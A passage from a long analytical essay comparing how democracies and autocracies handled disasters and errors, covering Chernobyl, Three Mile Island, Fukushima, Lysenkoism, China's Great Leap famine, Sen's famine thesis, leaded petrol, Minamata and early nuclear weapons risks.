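The accident happened during a test of whether a slowing turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps. On 25 April 1986 the operators ran the reactor at half power for about eleven hours. Xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons, built up in the core. Shortly after midnight, power fell to 30 megawatts, although the test required at least 700. The operators withdrew nearly all the control rods to raise the power, but it reached only 200 megawatts, and they went ahead with the test.

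The water entering the core was now close to boiling. The test began at 01:23:04 on 26 April, the pumps slowed, and more water turned to steam. About 36 seconds later the operators triggered an emergency shutdown, and the control rods started down, graphite ends first. Within seconds a surge of power destroyed the reactor. INSAG-7 describes the rods as probably a decisive contributor but does not say with certainty what started the surge.

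Soviet experts gave a different account to an international meeting in Vienna in August 1986. They blamed the Chernobyl accident on an extremely improbable series of violations by the operators. The IAEA's advisers found this plausible at the time but revised their view in 1992. No rule had forbidden running the reactor below 700 megawatts, although the Soviet experts had claimed that one did. The chief engineer had authorised switching off the emergency cooling system, and normal procedures required the operators to block one of the automatic shutdowns.

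The new report, INSAG-7, shifted much of the blame to the designers and to a regulator too weak to resist pressure for electricity production. It still faulted the operators, who had broken the rule on the minimum number of rods, and criticized them most for changing the test on the spot when the plant was not in the planned condition.

Soviet leaders already knew that operator error was only part of the cause. On 3 July 1986, more than seven weeks before the Vienna meeting, Boris Shcherbina, the head of the government's investigation, told the Politburo that RBMK reactors were "potentially dangerous" by design. The minutes, published in English in *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020), also record 1,042 emergency shutdowns in the industry over five years, 381 of them at RBMK stations. In Vienna, the Soviet delegation admitted some design faults, including the effect of steam, but did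 not mention the problem with the rods. Soviet experts first acknowledged that problem at another conference in 1987.

### The first days

The first official report to the Politburo said that firefighters had put out the fire and that there was no need to evacuate Pripyat, the town beside the Chernobyl plant. Vladimir Gubarev, a Soviet journalist, later told the Central Committee in a secret letter that the radiation there had been evident within an hour. He found that there was no evacuation plan and that local officials could do nothing without orders from Moscow, according to the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019). Buses began taking residents away around 2 p.m. on 27 April, about 36 hours after the explosion.

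The Soviet government did not tell the rest of the country about the explosion until the evening of 28 April, nearly three days later. By then Swedish scientists had detected the fallout and worked out roughly what had happened. On 1 May the authorities in Kyiv held the usual May Day parade.

Politburo papers show how officials handled the danger in private. On 8 May the health ministry raised the public's permitted radiation exposure tenfold, and up to fiftyfold in special cases. Another document recommended spreading contaminated meat across the country by mixing it into sausages and canned food, one part to ten parts of clean meat. Alla Yaroshinskaya, the journalist who obtained these papers, believes the higher limits explain why hospitals suddenly discharged thousands of patients. Her suspicion is reasonable, but the extracts she quotes do not prove it.

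Secrecy also meant that people did not believe Soviet officials when they told the truth. Their report of two deaths on the first day was correct, but according to an American memorandum, the whole intelligence community thought the figure "preposterous". Openness did not guarantee trust, however. Savranskaya notes that many Swedes were dissatisfied with their own government's information, partly because the figures kept changing.

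### Why estimates of the dead differ

Deaths among Chernobyl's plant and emergency workers in the first months are fairly easy to count, and the usual figure is about 30. A 2005 United Nations study attributed fewer than 50 deaths directly to radiation up to that point and projected an eventual total of about 4,000 among the most exposed groups. Greenpeace estimated 200,000 deaths from 1990 to 2004 alone.

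The main difficulty is that a cancer caused by radiation looks like any other cancer, so researchers have to calculate most of the deaths and cannot count them. About 240,000 clean-up workers served near the plant in 1986 and 1987. Suppose that each received 170 millisieverts, the estimated average for 1986, and that each sievert adds five percentage points to a person's risk of dying from cancer. The expected number of deaths is

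240,000 × 0.17 × 0.05 ≈ 2,000.

Applying the same rule to a hypothetical 500 million Europeans who each received half a millisievert adds 12,500 deaths to the estimate (500,000,000 × 0.0005 × 0.05). Nobody could detect these among the 100 million or more deaths that cancer would cause anyway. The estimated death toll therefore depends heavily on who is included and on whether very small doses do any harm, which scientists still dispute.

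Greenpeace's much higher figure depends largely on comparing death rates in contaminated and cleaner regions. This method is weak because death rates rose across the former Soviet Union in the 1990s for other reasons, including poverty and drink. The dispute is harder to settle because poor records leave no exact figures for the health of the roughly 600,000 clean-up workers.

### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

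Before dawn on 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. Misleading instrument readings led the operators to think the system was too full, so they cut the emergency water supply. About half the core melted, but little radioactivity reached the public.

President Jimmy Carter appointed an independent commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny. The commission found that a valve had stuck open in much the same way at an Ohio plant in 1977, and that operators there had also cut back the emergency water. More than a year before the Pennsylvania accident, an engineer at the company that made both reactors had warned colleagues that a repeat at full power might damage the core. The company did not pass the warning on to the plants.

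This closely resembles what happened after the Leningrad accident. The United States had a free press and a separate regulator, yet a technical warning from one power station did not reach another. The press was unlikely to have helped, because a brief valve failure in Ohio was not very newsworthy.

The two countries handled the aftermath differently. Local radio reported trouble at Three Mile Island within about five hours, though the operating company played it down. Two days passed before the governor advised pregnant women and small children nearby to leave. The Kemeny Commission published its findings in seven months and strongly criticised the regulator. The industry then set up an institute to share operating experience between plants. Soviet engineers could have used the same lessons, but the IAEA's director general wrote in the foreword to INSAG-7 that the Soviet Union had not acted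 on them.

Fukushima is evidence that democracy does not ensure good oversight. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the power station on Japan's east coast and cut off its electricity, and three reactors melted down. An independent commission set up by the Diet, Japan's parliament, reported in July 2012 that the disaster was man-made and resulted from collusion between the government, the regulator and the operator, TEPCO. The regulator and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that a large tsunami could knock out all power at the site, but they had put off acting. The regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear energy, an arrangement much like the Soviet one before 1984.

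The Japanese government declared an emergency within about four hours of the tsunami. But the parliamentary commission found that only about a fifth of the residents of the plant's home town knew of the accident when the government ordered the first evacuation that evening. TEPCO did not confirm until May that fuel had melted. Parliament replaced the regulator in 2012.

### Comparing the five accidents

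| Accident | Choice | Warning | Disclosure | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyshtym, 1957 | Secret plant with no outside consent | Residents could not know of the danger | Government silent for decades | Slow evacuation, with lessons kept secret |
| Windscale, 1957 | Haste to make plutonium | Instruments missed the hottest fuel | Prompt notice, but Macmillan withheld the full report | Inquiry depended on the Authority's experts |
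| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Regulator gave too little attention to human error | Manufacturer kept an engineer's warning to itself | Company played down the accident | Major reforms, but only after the accident |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Designers breached safety standards | Operators did not learn what designers knew | Residents and public waited days | Designer left a known fault in place for three years |
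| Fukushima, 2011 | Regulator let the operator delay protection | Both ignored the tsunami risk | Two months to confirm the meltdowns | Regulator replaced only after the disaster |

The democracies did not do much better at the first two stages. In all three democratic cases, designers, manufacturers or regulators either missed a danger or did nothing about it, and voters had no way to notice. Five accidents are not enough to establish which system has more of them. That comparison would require accident rates per reactor-year.

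Disclosure shows a clearer difference, but only in how soon the public heard anything at all.

| Accident | First public notice | Fullest early account made public |
|---|---|---|
| Kyshtym | Nearly 32 years | Not before 1989 |
| Windscale | 20.5 hours after staff saw red-hot fuel | 30 years |
| Three Mile Island | About 5 hours | 7 months |
| Chernobyl | About 36 hours in Pripyat, 68 hours nationally | About 5 to 6 years |
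| Fukushima | About 4 hours | 16 months |

Britain took far longer to publish the Penney report than the Soviet Union took to explain Chernobyl. The Soviet Union was more open about Chernobyl than it had been about Kyshtym because fallout crossed borders within two days, which made silence impossible, and because Mikhail Gorbachev was already loosening control over what people could say. These circumstances were unusual, so we can infer little from them about how a secure autocracy would handle an accident whose effects stayed within its borders.

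Both systems kept secrets, but they differed mainly in how long the basic facts stayed hidden and what it took to bring them out. The Penney report became public on a date set by law, and American campaigners got the CIA's files by requesting them under another law. The Soviet secrets came out through an exile, Swedish instruments and finally the collapse of the state. In December 1991, weeks before the Soviet Union ended, Yaroshinskaya, a member of its parliament, saw staff removing the deputies' archives. An official refused to let her copy the secret Chernobyl minutes, so she took them to a newspaper office that had a photocopier. She put a copy of the first set back in the safe and kept the original, in case the Communists returned to power.

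## Political control of science: Lysenkoism, famine and the correction of error

A government can also make a mistake that unfolds much more slowly than the reactor accidents, by adopting a false scientific theory and punishing scientists who object. The agronomist Trofim Lysenko dominated Soviet biology with such a theory for most of three decades. Some of his ideas then reached China and became part of the farming policy that preceded the deadliest famine on record.

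### What Lysenko claimed and what geneticists knew

Lysenko, a peasant's son from Ukraine, became known in the late 1920s for a technique called vernalisation. Farmers sow winter wheat in autumn because it needs a cold spell before it will flower, but a harsh winter can kill it. Lysenko proposed chilling the seed and sowing it in spring. American, Russian and German researchers had already studied the effect and had not found that it raised yields (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019, *Lysenkoism Against Genetics*). Lysenko claimed that it would raise yields greatly and that the treated plants would pass the change on to their offspring.

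Geneticists already knew that the claim about offspring was false. A plant inherits genes from its parents, and chilling a seed does not alter those genes to produce a desired trait. To develop a better variety, a breeder has to cross plants and select among their descendants for several generations. Lysenko and his chief ideologist, Isai Prezent, came to deny that genes existed and taught that growers could "retrain" a plant by changing its surroundings. Lysenko later denied that plants of the same species compete with one another.

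Genetics was at a political disadvantage because geneticists promised new crop varieties in four or five years, while Lysenko promised them in two or three. In 1929 four leading specialists called vernalisation promising and advised thorough testing first, but the government ordered its immediate use in 1931. By 1935 it was clear that the technique took an unrealistic amount of labour and could stop seeds from germinating. Lysenko blamed his failures on enemies, an explanation that appealed to Stalin, who was already turning to terror.

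### How Lysenko won

Nikolai Vavilov, the leading Soviet plant scientist, had travelled to about 50 countries to build a unique seed collection. He had also helped Lysenko's early career at the agriculture minister's request. He lost the presidency of the Lenin Academy of Agricultural Sciences in 1935, and Lysenko took the post in 1938. Between 1936 and 1938 the state shot 12 of the academy's 52 full members. In June 1939 Lysenko and Prezent complained to the prime minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that Vavilov's public remarks were anti-Soviet. The police arrested Vavilov in 1940, and he starved to death in prison in early 1943.

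At Vavilov's plant institute, at least ten leading researchers were shot or died in prison, twelve more spent years in prison or exile, and more than 26 lost their jobs. Borinskaya and colleagues compare this with Nazi Germany, which murdered two biologists and dismissed 39 for political and racial reasons.

Even so, geneticists went on teaching and criticising Lysenko until 1948, and after the war biologists sent the party's Central Committee many complaints about him. But another famine had killed about 2 million people, and Stalin wanted both a remedy and somebody to blame. In late 1946 he gave Lysenko 200 grams of seed from a branching wheat that farmers had already tried without success. Lysenko promised 15 tonnes a hectare, when ordinary wheat yielded less than one.

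In August 1948 about 700 people attended a week-long session of the academy. Stalin had reviewed Lysenko's speech. Only eight of the 56 speakers defended genetics or the freedom to study it. At the end Lysenko announced that the Central Committee had approved his report, and three of the eight recanted at once. Four more recanted later. The eighth, the geneticist Iosif Rapoport, refused, and the party expelled him. That autumn 127 teachers, including 66 professors, lost their jobs, and several thousand people eventually lost their posts or rank because of the session. Officials also destroyed textbooks and laboratory strains.

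Other scientists learned to lie about their work. Pavel Lukyanenko had used genetic methods to breed a high-yielding wheat that resisted rust disease, but he told the session that he had relied on Lysenko's biology. This is the dictator's dilemma applied to science, because Stalin had made it so dangerous to disagree with Lysenko that a real success in genetics reached him as evidence for Lysenko's theory.

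Party ideologists had planned a similar session to condemn relativity and quantum theory, but physics escaped because nuclear research was too important to the military. That fits Caplan's claim that such regimes perform well on goals they take seriously. It probably also helped that a bomb based on a false theory of the atom would not have exploded, whereas officials could always blame a poor harvest on drought or sabotage.

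### Why the error lasted until 1964

Stalin seems to have been losing patience with Lysenko before he died. The party expelled Prezent in 1951, and in 1952 Stalin let a botanical journal publish an article critical of Lysenko. But Khrushchev, who took over after Stalin's death in March 1953, believed Lysenko's promises of bigger harvests. In 1955 more than 300 scientists signed a letter demanding an end to Lysenko's control of biology. They included Yuli Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich, who had helped build the Soviet bomb. Lysenko lost the academy's presidency but stayed on as Khrushchev's adviser, and he was president again in 1961–62. Some geneticists found shelter in physics institutes.

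Lysenko lost government support only when the Central Committee removed Khrushchev in October 1964. By then the Soviet Union was no longer a personalist regime, so scientists could sign a protest letter without expecting to be shot, and the party could dismiss Lysenko's patron. But Lysenko kept government support for nine years after the letter, and the party had many other reasons to remove Khrushchev. A tacit ban on criticising Lysenko lasted until the mid-1980s. In 2014 a book praising him as a great scientist came out in Russia with support from a culture ministry programme.

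### Lysenko and the Soviet famines

About 6 million people died after the Soviet crop failures of 1932 and 1933, which came too early for Lysenko to be a likely cause. The government had only just ordered farms to try vernalisation, and Lysenko did not yet run an institute. Borinskaya and colleagues attribute the hunger to forced collectivisation, grain seizures and drought. Historians disagree about how much each of these contributed, but none of them depends on Lysenko. Popular accounts often blame him for the Soviet famines, including All That's Interesting's *Meet Trofim Lysenko, The Russian Agronomist Whose Pseudoscience Doomed Millions*.

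Lysenko's rise was more a result of the famine than a cause of it, because the famine left the government desperate for a quick remedy. He deserves blame for destroying Soviet genetics, for some of his opponents' deaths, and for years of lost progress in plant breeding. The resulting loss of grain is very hard to estimate, partly because he rejected statistics and many of his reported results were imaginary.

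### The Great Leap Forward

Lysenko's biology reached China through Soviet textbooks, and officials there persecuted geneticists. The government rehabilitated genetics in 1956, but soon afterwards geneticists suffered again, along with other scientists. In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a drive to industrialise within a few years and to merge farms into huge communes. His instructions to farmers included close planting and deep ploughing.

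Close planting was based on Lysenko's belief that plants of one species do not compete. Peasants sowed rice and wheat at several times the normal density, and many seedlings died because they competed for light, water and nutrients. Deep ploughing drew on the work of another Soviet agronomist, Terenty Maltsev. In some places peasants dug down a metre or more, which took a huge amount of labour and could bury the fertile soil.

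Local officials then reported impossibly large harvests. Some had ripe rice moved from several fields into one so that visitors would see a record crop. The government announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes for 1958, nearly double the roughly 200 million it later accepted. Procurement, the grain the state took to feed cities, build reserves and pay for imports, rose with these expectations. Communal kitchens served large meals until the grain ran out. The state had also moved many farm workers into industry.

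In July 1959 Mao's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, warned him of some of the problems in a private letter. Mao dismissed him and began a campaign against others with similar doubts. The state then took a larger share of the 1959 harvest than it had the year before, although the harvest was smaller. Famine deaths peaked in early 1960.

Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) report in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* that the government began to respond systematically only in the summer of 1960, when a large proportion of the victims were already dead. It ended the famine in 1961 by sending grain to the countryside and importing more than it exported. It also played down the number of deaths and blamed the weather and corrupt local officials.

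Estimates of the death toll range from 16.5 million to 45 million, with 30 million near the middle. They vary so much because demographers have to estimate how many deaths went unregistered and how many people would have died anyway.

*Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention* (Myhrvold-Hanssen, 2003) quotes a later speech in which Mao told his officials, "Without democracy you have no understanding of what is happening down below". By democracy he meant freer discussion inside the party, not elections. Even so, the admission is striking, because he had dismissed Peng for telling him what was happening.

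### Why some provinces suffered more

Meng, Qian and Yared studied 19 provinces that accounted for about 87% of the famine's deaths. They found that the countryside as a whole had enough food, because the 1959 harvest left about 2,329 calories a day for each rural person after procurement. They estimated that people needed an average of 804 calories a day to prevent death and 1,871 to support heavy work and healthy children. These figures rely on official harvest data, which Chinese statisticians corrected after Mao's death. But the state would have had to take 73% of the 1959 crop, several times the recorded rate, to push the average below the survival level. So the grain must have been very unevenly distributed.

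They also found that more people died in the provinces that produced more food per head, but only in the famine years. Officials in those provinces might have exaggerated their harvests most, so Meng and colleagues estimated production from weather and growing conditions instead, and found the same pattern. It also appeared at county level when they used the 1990 census to count survivors born around the famine.

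They argue that the state set each region's quota in advance from past harvests, aiming to leave everyone roughly enough to live and work on, and could not adjust the quota when the crop failed. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, officials plan to leave each region 220 kilograms of grain per person.

| | Productive region | Poorer region |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 400 | 240 |
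| Quota | 180 | 20 |
| Actual harvest, 15% lower | 340 | 204 |
| Left to eat | 160 | 184 |

The productive region ends up with less food even though it grew far more. Meng and colleagues estimate that this mechanism explains 32–43% of the famine's deaths. It would have operated even if every official had been honest. They also found that a province's productivity predicts its rise in deaths much better than zeal for Great Leap policies does, so bad farming methods were probably not the main reason some provinces suffered more than others.

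Rigid quotas are a feature of central planning, and an autocracy can exist without them. The political system is more relevant to why the quotas stayed in place after people began to starve. Meng and colleagues attribute the slow response to both a weak state apparatus and political tension.

Provincial leaders' ambition may have made the famine worse. Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, compared provinces led by full members of the Central Committee with those led by alternate members, who had more to gain from promotion. They reported that excess procurement was about 3% higher under alternate members and that political rank explained nearly 17% of the excess death rate.

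These numbers are not safe to rely on. In a 2023 notice, the American Political Science Review's editors warned that errors in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* may make its core findings unreliable and that the original data are unavailable. Kung (2014) used a better design in *The Emperor Strikes Back*. He compared leaders who ranked just above and just below the cut-off for full membership, who should have differed in little except status, and again found a gap in procurement. It remains plausible that career incentives mattered, but the size of their effect is uncertain.

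### Sen's thesis

Amartya Sen thinks the Chinese policies continued for three years because no opposition party, free newspaper or rival candidate could attack them. In *Democracy as a Universal Value*, Sen (1999) claims more generally that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. Famines mainly kill the poor, who lose the means to buy food even when it is available. A government can save them fairly easily, for example by offering paid work, and has strong reasons to do so if it faces elections and hostile newspapers. India had famines until 1943, four years before independence, and on Sen's account has had none since.

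The Bengal famine of 1943 killed about 3 million people under British rule. Britain was a democracy, but Bengalis could not vote out its government. Bengal had an elected provincial ministry, but relatively few people could vote for it and the British governor kept wide powers. Wartime censorship also limited what newspapers could print. The case is therefore consistent with Sen's thesis, but it also shows that a democracy can preside over a famine among people who cannot vote in its elections. Bowbrick (2020) argues in *Toxic famine research and how it suppresses its critics* that economists and statisticians have repeatedly refuted Sen's account of what caused the Bengal famine. Even if he is right, Sen's argument about political incentives could still hold, because a government under pressure can import food.

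The drought of 1966–67 in the Indian state of Bihar is a harder case. Sen counts it as a famine that public action averted. *Famine Mortality, Rational Political Inactivity, and International Food Aid* (Plümper and Neumayer, 2007) reports that official death rates, which are not very reliable, imply 50,000 to 175,000 extra deaths. The central government at first refused to accept that the crisis was severe, partly because the state government was out of favour. Elections gave politicians a reason to hide the crisis as well as to end it. The state's leaders would not declare a famine before an election, and their successors declared one in April 1967. Most of the grain that eventually arrived was American aid.

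Myhrvold-Hanssen objects that Sen never formally defines a famine. If Bihar does not count as one, Sen's thesis could become true by definition. Even so, a death toll in the tens or hundreds of thousands is far below China's, so there is much better evidence for the weaker claim that democracies avoid the very largest famines.

That claim also leaves out ordinary hunger. Myhrvold-Hanssen notes that 53% of Indian children under five were malnourished when he wrote, and argues that newspapers neglect this because it is not news. Sen agrees that his thesis has limits. In *Does Democracy Avert Famine?* (Massing, 2003), he says it would be a mistake to think democracy solves the problem of hunger. In 1989, he and the economist Jean Drèze calculated that India had about 3.9 million more deaths a year than it would have had at China's normal death rate. Every eight years, those extra deaths equalled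 the number of people who had died in China's famine. A free press seems to be much better at stopping sudden famines than at ending chronic hunger.

Statistics on famines support Sen's claim, but less decisively than his wording suggests. Plümper and Neumayer counted 35 deadly famines in developing countries between 1972 and 2000, most of which killed fewer than 1,000 people. Nine of the famines (26%) were in democracies. Slightly under a third of the countries were democratic, so democracies had almost as many famines as their share of countries would predict. The average death toll was about 43,000 in democracies and 82,000 in autocracies, but a few huge famines dominate both averages. Without the largest famine in each group, the averages fall to roughly 17,000 and 25,000.

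Plümper and Neumayer found fewer famine deaths in more democratic countries, even after controlling for income, civil war and food aid. However, in a simpler version of their model, the effect fell just short of statistical significance when they measured democracy on the Polity scale. They argue that any government may find it politically rational to do nothing when there are few victims, because everyone else has to pay for relief.

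Alex de Waal, a famine specialist, compared famines with V-Dem's scores for freedom of expression in the World Peace Foundation's *Famine in the Dark* (2025) and found that most large famines happened where expression was restricted. The main exception is the 1988 famine in southern Sudan, which happened under a parliamentary government with a relatively free press. The people of the south had little political influence in the capital. In a separate World Peace Foundation analysis of 22 famines in independent African countries, 13 happened in closed autocracies, eight in electoral autocracies and one in a democracy, Nigeria in 2016. But 17 of the 22 happened during armed conflicts, and liberal democracies have been rare in Africa, so the absence of famines in liberal democracies is weaker evidence than it looks.

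### Leaded petrol

Democracies have also let known poisons spread for decades. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that adding tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engines from knocking. In October 1924 lead poisoning at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey killed five workers and made dozens ill. Newspapers covered the deaths heavily, several cities and states banned the fuel, and the manufacturer suspended sales in 1925. At a public conference that year, the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that exhaust fumes would poison people too gradually for anyone to notice.

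A government panel studied drivers and garage workers for a few months and found no good reason to ban leaded gasoline. It recommended further research at public expense, but industry paid for most of the research over the next forty years. The leading expert, Robert Kehoe, ran a laboratory that depended on money from the companies that made and sold the lead additive. He held that lead was natural in the human body and harmless below a certain level.

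In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson showed that Americans carried perhaps a hundred times as much lead as their distant ancestors had. Oil companies stopped funding him, and he lost a government research contract. But he kept his job at the California Institute of Technology, and in 1966 he testified before a Senate committee. Congress passed a strong clean air law in 1970, and federal regulators issued the first limits on lead in petrol in 1973. The industry sued and lost. Carmakers also needed unleaded fuel by then, because lead ruins the catalytic converters they were fitting to meet other pollution rules. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

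The United Nations Environment Programme has estimated that ending the use of leaded petrol prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year. That figure relies heavily on modelling, but even a much smaller one would put leaded petrol among the worst technological mistakes of the century. Autocracies used it too, although the Soviet government reportedly restricted it in Moscow and some other cities before the American phase-out began.

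### Minamata

In Minamata, a town in southern Japan, the Chisso company's chemical factory used mercury to make acetaldehyde, an ingredient of plastics. From 1932 it discharged the waste into the sea, and methylmercury built up in the fish. In May 1956 Hajime Hosokawa, the director of the factory's hospital, reported an unknown disease of the nervous system among local people. In 1959 researchers at Kumamoto University identified organic mercury as the likely cause.

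Later that year Hosokawa fed factory waste to a cat, which developed the disease. Chisso stopped his experiments and kept the result secret. The company installed a water treatment system that did not remove the methylmercury, and paid victims small sums in return for giving up further claims. The health ministry dissolved the committee that had blamed organic mercury, and the trade ministry, which wanted to protect the chemical industry, resisted any conclusion that the factory was to blame.

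A second outbreak, caused by another company, appeared in Niigata in 1965. Chisso stopped using the process in May 1968, after a newer way of making acetaldehyde had made it obsolete. The government named the cause four months later. Hosokawa told a court about the cat in 1970, and in 1973 the court held Chisso liable. Japan has officially recognised about 3,000 victims of the two outbreaks, and tens of thousands of others have received some compensation. In 2004 the Supreme Court ruled that the state should have acted by the end of 1959.

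### How long the errors lasted

| Error | Who suppressed the evidence | What forced the correction | Years from good evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lysenko's biology | Lysenko and his patrons | Khrushchev's fall | 29 (1935–1964) |
| Great Leap policies | Mao, and officials who feared him | Mass starvation | 1 to 2 (1959–1961) |
| Leaded petrol in the United States | Manufacturers, mainly through research funding | Clean air law and catalytic converters | 8 to first limits, 31 to ban (1965–1996) |
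| Mercury at Minamata | Chisso, with official help | A new process and a second outbreak | 9 (1959–1968) |

These correction times do not favour democracy. The starting dates are matters of judgement, and counting from Henderson's warning in 1925 would give 48 years before the first American limits on lead. China corrected its error fastest, but only because the error was killing between 5 and 15 million people a year. Neither Japan nor the United States had a mistake of that size to correct, so comparing years alone makes Mao's record look somewhat better than it was.

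In both democracies, the correction also came once businesses no longer needed the poison. Voters and newspapers had been able to object for years with little effect, partly because the companies controlled the best evidence and the harm was gradual or local.

The cases differed much more in what happened to the critics than in their dates. Patterson lost funding and Hosokawa lost his experiment, but both lived to testify. Vavilov died in prison. Peng, whom Mao had already disgraced, died in custody in 1974 after years of abuse in the Cultural Revolution. A company could stop paying a scientist or swear him to silence, but it could not close every other laboratory in the country. The Soviet government came very close to doing that in genetics in 1948.

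## Nuclear weapons: who built them, who controlled them and who came close to war

The history of nuclear weapons is the strongest evidence against the view that democracies take fewer catastrophic risks. The United States built and tested the first atomic bombs, and in August 1945 it dropped two on Japanese cities, killing an estimated 110,000 to 210,000 people. No other country has used nuclear weapons in war. In the 1950s and 1960s, the United States also took more risks with its arsenal than the Soviet Union did, at least in peacetime.

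### The Trinity test and the atmosphere

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei release energy if they fuse. If a bomb's heat started this reaction, and the reaction heated the surrounding air enough to continue, it could spread around the world.

A nuclear explosion could start a fusion reaction that spreads through the atmosphere only if the hot air gained energy from fusion faster than it lost energy. It loses energy because its electrons give off radiation, which escapes through the transparent air. Teller and two colleagues analysed this in a secret report in August 1946. They chose the most dangerous assumption wherever they were unsure, and the losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin was thin only at temperatures that would have required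 a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres. Even so, they wrote that the argument was complex, lacked a satisfactory experimental basis and needed further work.

That report came thirteen months after the first nuclear test, Trinity, on 16 July 1945, and nobody is certain that the physicists had used exactly the same reasoning before the test. But they had done earlier calculations, and according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, they already knew that ignition was impossible when Enrico Fermi took mock bets on whether the test would end life on Earth. Scientists at another American weapons laboratory confirmed in 1979 that neither the air nor the oceans could burn in this way.

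The physicists seem to have settled among themselves whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Daniel Ellsberg, in *The Doomsday Machine*, found no evidence that they ever told the civilian authorities about the danger. Hitler did hear of it, and his armaments minister, Albert Speer, recalled that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" that the Earth might become a glowing star. This is weak evidence of a dictator's caution, because Germany largely gave up on the bomb for practical reasons. But the American decision to go ahead was not democratic either. Seventy scientists in Chicago signed a petition against using the bomb on Japan without first offering terms, but it never reached President Harry Truman.

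### Castle Bravo

The ignition risk turned out to be imaginary, but the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test of 1 March 1954 did produce fallout. Its yield was 15 megatons instead of the planned 6, about 1,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

Sources differ on how many people Castle Bravo exposed to fallout. According to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test, the Worst Nuclear Test* (2014), the task force evacuated 236 Marshall Islanders and 28 American servicemen, and fallout also contaminated 23 Japanese fishermen. Kunkle and Ristvet's *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore* (2013), an official history for an American defence agency, gives about 665 overexposed island residents, probably because its count includes people the task force never evacuated.

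Kunkle and Ristvet also dispute the usual explanations. On 18 February the bomb's designers had sent the task force an upper limit of 15 megatons for safety planning, so the size of the explosion was not a complete surprise. They argue that even the expected yield would have contaminated the inhabited atolls. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, blamed a shift in the wind, but the task force's weather officers protested that their forecast had been essentially correct. So the islanders probably suffered because of a bad prediction of where fallout would land, rather than an unforeseeable explosion.

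*The Bravo Accident* describes how forecasters downgraded the weather to unfavourable at midnight before the test. The task force moved its ships 50 miles further away but went ahead with the test while the islanders were still at home. It evacuated the people of Rongelap and Utirik only two days after the explosion, though Strauss later claimed it had done so immediately. The fishing boat had been 14 miles outside the official danger area, which existed to keep spies out and had little to do with radiation.

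The public learned of the test because the boat reached port on 14 March with a sick crew. American officials then refused, for security reasons, to tell the Japanese doctors what the fallout contained. One fisherman died in September. The United States paid Japan $2 million in January 1955, but the islanders exposed to Bravo received nothing until the mid-1960s. According to the journalist Daniels, the people of Rongelap went home in 1957 and left again in 1985 because the atoll was still contaminated.

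A Soviet test in Kazakhstan in August 1956 reportedly put more than 600 people in the city of Ust-Kamenogorsk in hospital with radiation sickness, and the rest of the world did not find out for decades. Neither the Soviet nor the American government had asked the people downwind of its tests for their consent. But the Marshall Islanders petitioned the United Nations within two months of the American Bravo test, and protests over Bravo helped bring about the 1963 treaty banning tests in the atmosphere.

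### Bombers on alert

From the late 1950s the Strategic Air Command, which ran American bombers and land-based missiles, kept some bombers in the air with hydrogen bombs aboard, so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. In January 1961 one of these bombers broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two bombs. One went through most of the steps needed to explode, and a government engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a disaster. Another bomber collided with a refueling plane over Palomares, Spain, in 1966 and scattered plutonium over farmland. After a third crashed near Thule, Greenland, in January 1968, the government ended the flights.

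The Pentagon has acknowledged 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used the American record to compare the theory that well-run organisations can operate dangerous technology almost without failure with the theory that serious accidents are inevitable in complicated systems that leave little time to correct mistakes. The near misses he found in the archives gave more support to the second theory, although the absence of an accidental nuclear war had seemed to favour the first.

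Some of these near misses came from safety measures. The bomber that crashed near Thule was monitoring an early-warning radar so that commanders would know whether a loss of contact with it meant an attack or a breakdown. If the bomber had hit the radar, or if its bombs had exploded, commanders might have concluded that war had begun. Sagan also found that the services tended to blame individuals and play down near misses, so they learned less than they could have.

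As far as anyone outside knows, the Soviet Union did not fly routine patrols with nuclear bombs aboard. That was the safer choice, and Western radar would probably have detected such patrols. The number of Soviet accidents is harder to establish because nobody has a Soviet list to compare with the Pentagon's. Most of the known ones involved submarines, such as the one that sank in the Pacific in 1968, and those accidents were hard to hide from other navies. Sagan could write his book because American archives were open enough to show how badly things had gone.

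### Who could order a launch

Civilian control of the American bomb began with President Truman. According to The Republic of Agora (2025), the military was preparing a third bomb for 19 August 1945 when Truman told it to use no more without his explicit approval. In 1946, Congress gave custody of the weapons to a civilian commission. Truman's rule kept generals from starting a nuclear war, but it also let a president start one without anyone else's consent, as presidents still can.

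Presidents then secretly delegated some of this authority to military commanders, as the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) documents. In 1956 President Dwight Eisenhower allowed air defence forces to use nuclear weapons against incoming bombers. In late 1959 he approved instructions that let three senior commanders fire nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to consult the president or had killed him. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, an aide to President John F. Kennedy, warned that a commander might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". But Kennedy left the instructions in force, and Lyndon Johnson renewed them in 1964.

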